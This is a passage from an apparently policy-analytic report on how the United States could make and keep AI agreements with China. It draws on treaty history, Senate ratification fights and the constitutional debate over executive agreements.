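Political support is harder to control for. An agreement that both parties like can win 67 votes, but it would probably survive a change of president without them. The vote may therefore be a sign of the support that keeps the agreement in force, rather than the reason it lasts. Likewise, the opponents who lead a president to avoid the Senate will still be around when the next president takes office. To isolate the effect of the vote, a researcher would need agreements that had equal support but took different routes for unrelated reasons, and there are few of those.

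### Eight agreements compared

| Agreement | Form in US law | Vote in Congress | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline with Moscow, 1963 | Executive agreement | None | Upgraded several times, never ended |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Executive agreement | None | Never ended |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Article II treaty | Senate, 88–2 | US left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missile (INF) treaty, 1987 | Article II treaty | Senate, 93–5 | US left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
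| New START, 2010 | Article II treaty | Senate, 71–26 | Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Non-binding instrument | Opponents failed to block it | US left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | None | US left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 |
| Islamabad memorandum with Iran, 2026 | Reported to Congress as non-binding | None found | 60-day term ended in August without the planned talks |

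The two missile treaties that the United States left had each been in force for about thirty years, and New START lasted the full fifteen years its text allowed. The United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three years, and its first stint in the Paris Agreement lasted four. Martin's theory predicts this pattern, but eight well-known cases prove little.

The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement do not fit this pattern. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments agreed the following June to set up a direct teleprinter link. The 1972 agreement barred American and Soviet captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships or making mock attacks on them, and it required the two navies to meet regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

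Both arrangements were cheap, made each side safer whatever the other was planning, and harmed no American party or industry. The navies also had officers whose job was to keep the agreement working. The Geneva talks on AI lost the officials in a similar role when the administration changed.

But an agreement can remain in force and still fall out of use. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the Russian and American presidents was not being used, although nobody had abolished it.

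#### The Paris Agreement

The Obama administration wanted to join the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, where it expected to lose. Shortly before the final session, American negotiators found that, under the text, rich countries "shall" cut their emissions across the whole economy. They insisted on "should", because a binding duty would have been hard to accept without a Senate vote. The change let Obama join but left the American target without legal force.

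Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Leaving took more than three years, because the agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's wait. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, only the one-year wait applied.

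During Trump's first term, the exit clause protected American membership better than Senate approval might have. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which 88 senators had approved, required only six months' notice to withdraw.

### Why can a president leave a treaty alone?

The Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan to establish diplomatic relations with Beijing. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1955. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's agreement to end it.

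In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court threw the case out without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Powell disagreed, but thought the case had come too early because Congress as a whole had not opposed Carter. Only Justice Brennan would have ruled that Carter had the power to end the treaty, and only because it followed from the power to recognise foreign governments.

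Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority. When George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 32 members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case. In 2019 Congress required the president to give it 120 days' warning before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department later said the requirement was unconstitutional. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or a new law. No court appears to have ruled on that ban.

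Powell's opinion suggests that Congress would have a better case if it set limits on withdrawal when it first approved an agreement. A statute can also outlast the agreement it was written for. If Congress passed a law to license large AI training runs under a treaty and a president later withdrew from that treaty, the licensing rules would stay in force until Congress repealed them, unless the law said otherwise, though the president could enforce them weakly.

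### The Iran deal of 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration made the deal as a political commitment. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why it was not a treaty, he said that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

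Congress had already secured a role for itself. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25, and Obama signed it that May. Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains how it works:

- Within five days of reaching any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme, the president must send Congress the text and all related documents.
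- The Secretary of State must assess whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and the president must certify that the agreement serves American security.
- For 30 days the president may not lift sanctions that Congress imposed by statute. (The period was 60 days in 2015, because the deal arrived in the summer.)
- Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. The resolution would not cancel the agreement, but it would stop the president from lifting sanctions under it.

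Thirty-four senators are enough to defeat a treaty, but under the act, the same number could save the deal by upholding the president's veto of a resolution against it.

Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the Iran nuclear deal, but it went ahead without Obama needing to use his veto. On 10 September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed. The next day the House voted 269 to 162 against a measure approving the deal.

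In March 2015, 47 Republican senators who opposed the nuclear deal warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

#### The American exit

Iran's sanctions relief depended on waivers that presidents had to renew every few months, so a president could end it by doing nothing. The review act also required the president to certify regularly that Iran was complying. Trump refused to do so in October 2017, which gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast procedure, but Congress did not. On 8 May 2018 Trump left the deal and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Iran began to exceed those limits about a year later.

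The Iran deal might not have survived as a treaty either, since Trump left the INF treaty a year after leaving the deal. But a treaty would have needed the votes of at least 21 Republican senators in 2015, so if it had passed, it would have had defenders in Trump's own party. Iran might not have accepted terms that could win those votes.

### The Islamabad memorandum of 2026

The review act has no expiry date, so it was still in force when Trump negotiated with Iran. Military attacks on Iran had twice halted the talks, in June 2025 and in February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a war. A ceasefire followed in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding. The text in Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) has 14 points and leaves most of the hard questions for a final deal, which the two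 sides were to negotiate within 60 days.

Under the memorandum, both countries declared an end to the fighting. Washington would begin lifting its naval blockade and let Iran export oil at once. Iran repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons and promised to leave its nuclear programme as it was. The two sides would later agree on how to dispose of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under international supervision. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the initial deal would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

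#### Did the review act apply?

Trump had told reporters at a summit in France that he had never thought about sending the memorandum to Congress, "but I will", according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wanted a full review. The White House sent the text on 18 June. Four days later, before the 30 days were over, the Treasury issued a licence that paused the oil sanctions.

Hollis and Orde Kittrie, another former State Department lawyer, disagree about Iran policy but agree that the act covered the memorandum. They point out in *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Congress received neither the verification report nor the president's certification, and saw no sign of the side arrangements. Vice President Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements", some only oral, and the envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly mentioned a letter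 inviting inspectors into Iran's nuclear sites.

The administration seems to have relied on a Justice Department opinion that it has not published. Kittrie's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (International Law and Security Forum) calls the opinion surprising, because the act covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme, binding or not. The best defence may be one the Congressional Research Service described before the text came out. If Iran promised only to negotiate limits later, a lawyer could call the document an "agreement to agree" and argue that it fell outside the act. That argument is hard to reconcile with Iran's promise to keep its nuclear programme unchanged in the meantime.

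Members of both parties in Congress wanted a review. Republican Senator Lindsey Graham expected any nuclear deal to come to Congress for "review and a vote" and wanted Vance to help present it, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). Three senior House Democrats, Meeks, Smith and Himes, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask when the administration would comply with the act. An article in Just Security argued for repealing the act because a wait of about 35 days would block the immediate relief promised to Iran and could end the diplomacy.

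Neither house appears to have voted on the memorandum itself. Members had also been reluctant to confront Trump over the war. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations* reports that the House and Senate had rejected nine measures to end the hostilities since early March.

Nixon (2026) of the Cato Institute argues in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* that Congress should pass more laws requiring a president to report an agreement and wait before carrying it out. But the Iran case shows that the executive decides first whether such a law applies, and the other government may already have received its reward by the time anyone can challenge that decision.

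#### What remains of it

American and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes again within ten days of the signing. In late June they agreed to stop and meet for talks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. The memorandum's 60-day term ended on 17 August. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that neither side announced an extension, while The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* cites a Saudi channel's report that the two sides had agreed to prolong the ceasefire.

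By early December the talks were still stalled and the two countries were exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said "There is no trust". But Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that a day earlier he had called the memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, so even an expired political text can save negotiators from starting again.

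The memorandum's failure is weak evidence about the value of a vote in Congress. The two sides had been at war that spring and had not resolved their main disputes, and approval by both houses would not have changed that.

### Which AI agreements need to last?

An incident channel (Model A) is useful every day it works, and if a later president closed it, neither side would have given up much. The hotline suggests that a president can set up a similar channel without a vote and that it can last for decades. Regular meetings between the people who answer the line would probably do more to keep it open than a Senate resolution.

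Whether a human-involvement pledge (Model B) lasts matters little if each side has its own reasons for restraint. It would matter more if armed forces designed their weapons around the pledge. A navy that had spent ten years designing systems to need a human operator could not quickly redesign them after its rival dropped the pledge. Joint safety testing (Model C) becomes more valuable over several years as the two teams learn to work together, but each side keeps what it has learned if the other leaves. Governments can further reduce the risk by making each exchange worthwhile on its own.

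Durability matters most for a verified training cap (Model D). China would have to open its data centres and halt its largest projects at the start, but it would be protected only while the United States also held back. The chips would still exist, so a country that left could soon begin training again. Because the United States has more of the best chips, Beijing might fear an American exit more than Washington would fear a Chinese one.

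An invented example shows how Beijing might discount a president's promise. Suppose the cap is meant to run for six years, two under the president who signs it and four under the next. Beijing gains 10 units from each year of American restraint but loses 50 at the start by joining.

| Chance that the next president keeps the cap | Expected benefit to Beijing | Cost | Does Beijing join? |
|---|---|---|---|
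| Certain | 20 + 40 = 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Three in four | 20 + 30 = 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| One in two | 20 + 20 = 40 | 50 | No |

In Putnam's terms, a president who bypasses Congress enlarges the American win-set (the range of deals that could win approval at home) but may shrink the Chinese one, because Beijing would accept some terms only if it expected the agreement to last. Beijing has good reason to consider whether it will, since China was a party to the Iran deal that Washington left, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

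Negotiators could reduce the problem by spreading out what Beijing gives up. If Beijing gave up about 8 a year instead of 50 at the start, it would gain in every year that the cap held, and the next American election would matter much less. Both countries might begin with a few of their largest data centres and add others once inspections had worked. A long notice period for withdrawal would also help, as it did in the Paris Agreement, by giving the other side time to prepare. Support from both American parties would be worth more to Beijing than either of these measures, because it would raise the chance that the next president wanted to stay.

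## How have governments won approval for agreements with adversaries?

American presidents have several times won support from both parties for agreements with adversaries, but they usually had to give senators something in return. The table covers six arms control agreements, four with Moscow and two open to every country.

| Agreement | President who sought approval | Vote | Main concessions at home |
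|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Senate 88–2, House 329–7 | New weapons; a demand for equal levels next time |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None; shelved in January 1980 | Faster growth in defence spending |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1987 | Reagan, Republican | Senate 93–5 | A condition fixing the treaty's meaning |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Clinton, Democrat | Senate 74–26, in 1997 | 28 conditions; reorganisation of an agency |
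| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | Senate 48–51, in 1999 | Money to maintain weapons without testing |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | Senate 71–26 | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |

### Six fights over approval

The SALT I interim agreement limited each side's construction of new long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union was left with more missiles, though the American ones were better. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz describe in *The Ratification Premium* how Nixon won over the doubters. The military chiefs got money for a new submarine and a new bomber, though Henry Kissinger later said funding them was something the administration was "determined to do anyway". Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, objected to the unequal numbers but settled for White House support for his amendment, which called for equality in any later treaty.

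Carter had to keep that promise, and hawks trusted him less. He had cancelled the new bomber and spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons. Jackson compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The administration turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat whose judgement on military matters other senators followed. Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. Carter resisted in July 1979 but agreed to about 4 percent in December. By then a row over Soviet troops in Cuba had delayed the hearings, and Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage. Two weeks after his concession, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the vote. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book about the fight, thinks the treaty would have passed in mid to late August. Nobody can verify that, but the delay clearly hurt the treaty's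 chances.

Reagan had little trouble winning Senate approval for the INF treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. The Senate's main condition, meant to protect its own power, was that the treaty keep the meaning the administration had explained to senators. The Senate set this condition because the administration had announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1985, allowing tests that senators believed they had voted to forbid.

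President George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention a week before he left office, so Bill Clinton had to get it through the Senate. Clinton's supporters called off a vote in 1996 after the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, opposed the agreement. The following April, Clinton accepted 28 conditions. He also agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, as Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted. Senators then struck five more conditions that would have wrecked the agreement, including one that would have made the United States wait until Russia had ratified. Helms still voted no, but Dole had changed his mind, and 29 Republicans voted yes.

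Clinton made his main concession on the test ban treaty too early. In 1995 he promised about $4.5 billion a year for a programme to keep nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. The laboratories had the money long before the vote, so it gave senators no reason to vote for the treaty. Helms held the treaty in committee for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, the Republican leadership suddenly offered to hold one within days, and the Democrats accepted before they had the numbers. Sixty-two senators then asked for a postponement, but a few hard-line Republicans refused. Even Richard Lugar, the Republican who had done most for the chemical weapons treaty, opposed this one. Only four Republicans supported it. According to Bower (2008), observers considered it the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

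Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START. In May 2010 he offered $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons, and he added $4.1 billion after Republicans gained seats in November. His officials contacted Jon Kyl, the Republican his colleagues trusted on the subject, at least thirty times. Kyl still opposed the treaty, but Obama kept the funding offer in place, and another conservative, Bob Corker, supported the treaty. George W. Bush had won approval for a similar treaty with Russia in 2003 with no votes against it, although critics complained that it had almost no verification of its own.

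### Hawks, doves and the price of a treaty

"Only Nixon could go to China" is a common explanation for this difference. Voters supposedly trust a hawk who makes peace because a hawk would need a good reason to do it. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments and found that hawks do have an advantage at home.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027 and a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove, and as a Republican or a Democrat. In half of the stories the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half nothing changed. Compared with doing nothing, the peaceful gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk. If China then took advantage,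 both lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support and the dove still lost some.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that reputation matters to people reading a short fictional scenario. It is weaker evidence about treaties, because a president mostly has to persuade senators and the public may know little about the agreement. In a Pew survey just before the New START vote, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

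Kreps and colleagues therefore modelled the bargaining in the Senate. In their model, each politician wants to spend less on weapons but also wants a larger share of whatever the two rivals are competing for. Let m be the share of American resources that goes to the military, f the rival's share, and g the politician's hawkishness. The politician's benefit is then:

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

A hypothetical example shows why doves have a problem. Two rival countries each spend 25 percent of their resources on the military, and a treaty would cut both to 16 percent. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 25 percent.

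| Politician | No treaty | Both sides cut | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish president (g = 1.2) | 1.35 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| Senator with the deciding vote (g = 1) | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Dovish president (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The senator, the hawkish president and the dovish president all gain if both sides cut spending. If the rival cheats, the senator and the hawk would have been better off without a treaty, but the dove, who wanted to spend less anyway, still gains. Suppose the president knows whether the rival will cheat and the senator does not. The senator can then trust a treaty signed by a hawk, because a hawk would sign only if the rival was going to comply. A dove would sign either way, so the senator learns nothing about the rival from a dove's signature.

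A dove can solve this by winning the support of a well-informed hawk in the Senate, as Carter tried to do with Nunn. The president may have to offer concessions in return, usually military spending that the treaty does not limit. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the "ratification premium". Other senators can still learn something from an endorsement they know the president won through concessions, because a hawk would demand more to support an unsafe treaty. By this account, a dove could also have gone to China, but would have had to make larger concessions to win support at home.

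The historical evidence consists of two pairs of treaties, SALT I with SALT II and Bush's treaty with New START. Each pair differed in more than the president. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged SALT II, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before the New START vote. But the payments are well documented, and world events alone can't easily explain why one treaty passed without opposition while a similar one cost $85 billion. The model also implies that the premium rises as the parties move apart, which gives dovish presidents a stronger reason to avoid the Senate.

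The other country's leader matters too. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies, where leaders have no voters to convince. Goldfien's examples are Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. The two conflicts were very different, so geography or the balance of power is unlikely to explain both results. But because both ended in peace, they cannot show that other pairings do worse. Mattes and Weeks (2022) support part of the argument in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*. They found that the public responds better to a peace offer from a foreign dove, who seems more sincere.

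#### Do the 2026 summits fit?

None of this research covers the 2026 summits, so applying it to them is an inference. Trump is only partly a hawk on China. He raised tariffs, but he also let Nvidia sell it better chips and has sought deals with Xi. A hawk's advantage depends on seeming reluctant to make a deal, and Trump has often seemed eager. In his first term, Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation might help him win support for a deal with North Korea, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical. Few people would call Xi a dove, so Goldfien's theory gives little reason for optimism either.

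Congress said little after the summits, but this doesn't show that being a hawk on China helped Trump, because the announcements conceded so little that a dove might have got the same response. Trump's views on AI may help him more than his views on China. He opposes strong regulation, so if he asked for a cap on AI training, sceptical senators would have reason to think that something had frightened him. A Democrat who had favoured regulation for years would probably need a hawk's endorsement, and would have to offer something in return.

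### Seven devices for winning consent

Involving legislators in negotiations can help an agreement win approval. Woodrow Wilson took no sitting senator to Paris in 1919, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. The American delegation that negotiated the United Nations Charter in 1945 included senior senators from both parties, and the Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2. In 1985 the Senate set up a group to observe the arms talks in Geneva. Observers can warn negotiators which terms the Senate would reject, and can later vouch for the text. Access does not guarantee support, however. Senator Jon Kyl visited the New START negotiators in Geneva in 2009 and returned with more objections.

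**Advance authority with a guaranteed vote.** In trade law, Congress sets goals for the negotiations and promises to vote by a deadline, without amendments, if the president follows its rules. This reassures the other country that Congress will not rewrite the text. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains that the Justice Department accepts this arrangement as long as the president may decline it. However, either house can weaken the guarantee by changing its own rules. In 2008 the House suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011.

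**Waiting periods.** Some laws, like the Iran review act, make the president wait before an agreement can take effect. Depending on the law, the agreement then takes effect either unless both houses of Congress object or only if both approve it. The delay gives opponents time to organise, but only if the president accepts that the law applies.

**Side payments.** Obama's funding for nuclear weapons worked because he kept it available until the vote. Clinton's funding for the laboratories failed, and Carter's concession came too late. Such payments can also undo part of what a treaty achieves, so a dovish leader's treaty may cut military effort by much less than the headline number.

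Senator Henry Jackson's demand about the next arms treaty caused Nixon almost no difficulty but became a burden for Carter. Conditions that the president must certify can delay an agreement for years. The United States and China signed an agreement on civilian nuclear power in 1985. Congress approved it on condition that the president certify China's good conduct on nuclear exports, and it did not come into operation until 1998.

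A senator who doubts an agreement may accept it if it expires after five years. The SALT I limits were easier to defend because they were temporary. But an expiry date also means the two governments must negotiate again by a set date, whatever their relations are by then.

**Public deliberation.** Long hearings let senators learn the details and find experts they trust. The Senate debated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for only a few days in 1999, which gave wavering Republicans good reason to vote no. But long hearings also delay the vote. The Senate spent months considering SALT II, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan before senators voted. It may be best to hold most of the hearings before the president signs.

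### How could they help a training cap?

A verified training cap (Model D) would need most of these devices at once.

| Device | Possible use in Model D | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators at the talks | Members of both parties and both houses observe the negotiations on inspections | An opponent uses the access to build a case against the deal |
| Advance authority | A law sets the goals and promises a vote on one bill with the cap, penalties and budget | Either house suspends the timetable |
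| Waiting period | Congress studies the text for 60 days before the cap starts | Companies rush to finish large training runs |
| Side payments | Money for cyber defence and conventional forces | Purchases of AI chips that weaken the cap |
| Conditions | The cap starts once inspectors have counted the largest chip clusters in China | Beijing demands that Americans go first |
| Expiry date | The American law lapses unless Congress renews it | Beijing will not give up much for a short promise |
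| Public deliberation | Hearings, and a trial inspection of an American data centre | A crisis with China during the delay |

Advance authority looks the most useful, because the cap needs new law in any case and Beijing would want assurance that Congress would vote. An early expiry date looks the least useful, because China would make its largest sacrifices at the start.

The premium could also be far higher than for a missile treaty. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups fight over arms control, while many get involved in trade agreements, informing Congress and seeking compensation. A training cap would be more like a trade agreement in this respect. AI companies would lobby hard, and they know more about their models than the president or senators do. That makes it harder to find an endorser with no stake in the outcome.

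Any hawk who endorsed the cap would have to answer McBride and Thierer, who argue that such agreements will never bind illiberal states and that rivals would use American restraint to catch up. They note that China refused to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI at an international conference. Their objection is strong against a promise without inspections but weaker against Model D, because an American government that found cheating could resume training, though it might by then have lost some of its lead.

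### What have people proposed for AI?

The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more detailed.

In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and nearly every other country would eventually join. Those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. A country that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement needs this threat because a single project anywhere could endanger everyone.

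The clause on strikes applies to members as well as outsiders. Each member would promise not to retaliate against another's "measured" action. If China had credible evidence of a secret American project and sabotaged the data centre, the United States would have promised not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards. That clause seems very unlikely to win the votes of 67 senators, or funding from a House majority. Senators could attach a condition excluding attacks on American territory, but China would surely want the same exclusion, and the threat of strikes would then apply only to other countries.

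The draft covers domestic approval in much less detail. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, but could appear if leaders and the public understood the danger. They discuss persuasion more than votes. Each country would have to pass the laws needed to punish forbidden research, and a technical body could later change which research is forbidden. Senators would therefore be voting for rules that could become stricter without another vote. Congress could partly address this by requiring its own approval for any major change, using the Senate's INF condition as a model.

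The inspection rules could also divide potential supporters. The council would have to agree by consensus to any inspection of a suspect site, so China and the United States could apparently each block inspections on their own soil. That would reassure senators worried about American trade secrets but alarm those worried about Chinese cheating. Once the council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, leaving little time to get a warrant from an American court.

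Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. This part of their plan fits the history of arms control best. Nixon easily won a vote on a modest five-year limit, and the harder questions came later. But a staged approach takes time, and they think delay makes the chips harder to track.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

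Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed banning superintelligent AI in the United States, whatever China does. They announced their bill in September 2026, and it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, says the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

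The summary's only point on the rest of the world is that American policy would be to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls, so that nobody could develop superintelligence anywhere. It does not name China or say whether an agreement would go to the Senate or to both houses. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, goes slightly further and says the bill would "direct" the United States to seek agreements. A president might treat that as advice. The Congressional Research Service cites a federal appeals court that refused to enforce a law ordering the State Department to negotiate over sea turtles, because the law intruded on the president's powers. Non-binding resolutions have sometimes achieved more, helping to bring about both NATO and the World Bank.

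Passing the domestic law first would make a later agreement easier to approve, since American companies would already be subject to the ban. But it would weaken the American negotiators, because Beijing would get American restraint without promising anything and could wait. The bill's supporters could reply that an American company's superintelligence would endanger Americans whether or not China built one too.

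Congress could avoid some of this problem by passing a conditional law, under which the American limits would take effect only when the president certified that China had accepted equal limits and inspections. Congress would vote before the talks ended, and China would know what it could get by agreeing.

Such a law might attract unusual supporters. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon both already oppose data centres, though it was unclear how much support the bill would receive. Some AI executives have also endorsed mutual restraint. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and reports a similar statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.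 Undecided senators might take these endorsements seriously because the companies would bear much of the cost of slowing down. But an executive who expects China to refuse risks little by making the offer, so these endorsements would be more convincing if the companies also backed a specific bill.

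## Is an agreement legitimate if only the executive consented?

Acting alone, a US president can lawfully make some promises to China about AI, and the hotline with Moscow shows that such promises can last. It is still an open question whether one official has the right to commit everyone else.

### The case for leaving it to the president

The oldest argument for leaving foreign affairs to the executive comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he gave the name "federative" to a country's power over war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with outsiders. No common law or judge stands above countries. A legislature can write rules in advance for its own citizens but not for foreigners, because the right response to foreigners depends on what they do next. Locke therefore left foreign affairs largely to the prudence of whoever held the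 federative power. In practice that meant the executive, since enforcing laws at home and dealing with outsiders both require command of the country's armed force.

This reasoning suits an incident channel (Model A), because no statute could tell a duty officer in advance what to ask when a strange program turns up in a Chinese command network. It is a poor fit for a verified training cap (Model D), since most of the cap would consist of standing rules for American companies, with thresholds, licences and penalties. Those rules are legislation by Locke's own distinction, even if a foreign government asked for them.

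In their 1788 essays defending the proposed US Constitution, John Jay and Alexander Hamilton both stressed secrecy and speed in diplomacy. Jay argued in *The Federalist 64* that informants would trust a president to keep a secret, but not the Senate, let alone a large popular assembly. He added that diplomatic opportunities pass quickly, so days or even hours can matter.

But Jay was defending a system that included the Senate. He argued that secrecy and speed matter most in the preparatory steps of a negotiation, and that a president who needs the Senate's consent can convene it at any time. That is a good reason to let Bessent negotiate with Beijing in private, but not to skip a vote on the result.

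A more modern argument is that voters have already consented, because they elected the president and can remove one whose agreements they dislike. Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, replies that voters cannot punish agreements they have never heard of, and that a presidential election is a very crude check. Someone who hates an agreement may still vote for the president who made it because the economy is doing well. Presidents also cannot run for a third term, so they may face no further election for as much as half of their time in office.

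Secrecy is less of a problem for the 2026 summits, which journalists covered closely. But elections are a blunt way for voters to consent to a specific policy, and that is a serious problem here. Trump's team showed little interest in AI talks with China when it took office in January 2025, so the voters who had just elected him can hardly have been choosing those talks.

Voters choose a person to exercise judgement rather than a list of policies, and a defender could use this to justify an agreement that only the executive approved. But voters choose members of Congress in the same way, and the presidency is an office with limits, so winning it does not show how far its powers reach.

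### Why the framers brought in the Senate

Hamilton favoured a strong presidency but opposed giving the president the whole treaty power. In *Federalist, no. 75*, he called it "utterly unsafe and improper" to entrust that power to an official elected for four years. He argued that a king has too much at stake in the country to betray it, but a president of modest means, who will soon be a private citizen again, might take a bribe, and an ambitious one might trade the national interest for a foreign power's help. Hamilton also saw the fact that treaties operate as laws as a strong reason to give at least part of the legislature a say.

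James Madison developed the point about law in 1793, after President Washington declared the country neutral in the war between Britain and France. Hamilton defended the declaration with a broad theory of executive power. In *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4*, Madison replied that the executive's job is to carry out existing laws, whereas a treaty creates new law. A president who made treaties alone would be writing the laws he enforced. In a fuller text of *Helvidius No. I*, Madison also dismissed Locke as a guide to the subject because Locke's view was "warped by a regard to the particular government of England", where the king made the treaties.

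The concern about making law mostly does not apply to a promise that is not legally binding, because such a promise changes no American's legal duties. The concern about temptation still applies, since a president who hoped for business abroad after leaving office could favour a foreign government with a non-binding promise as easily as with a treaty. So the framers' reasons support some outside check on a human-involvement pledge (Model B), though not necessarily a vote.

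Jay and Hamilton wanted the Senate to vote on treaties because they valued its caution and experience, not because they sought popular consent in the modern sense. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, and Jay thought this better than letting the people elect them. Both men also wanted to keep treaties away from the House of Representatives, which they thought was too large and changed members too often. The case for a Senate vote is stronger today because Americans now elect their senators.

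### Promises the public does not see

American practice has moved far from the framers' design. The United States made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements from 1939 to 1989, according to a draft guide by the American Law Institute posted on The ALI Adviser in 2026. A supporter of presidential power could say that Congress and the public have accepted the change. Locke would have taken this argument seriously, because he thought rulers gain discretion when the people see them use it well and do not object.

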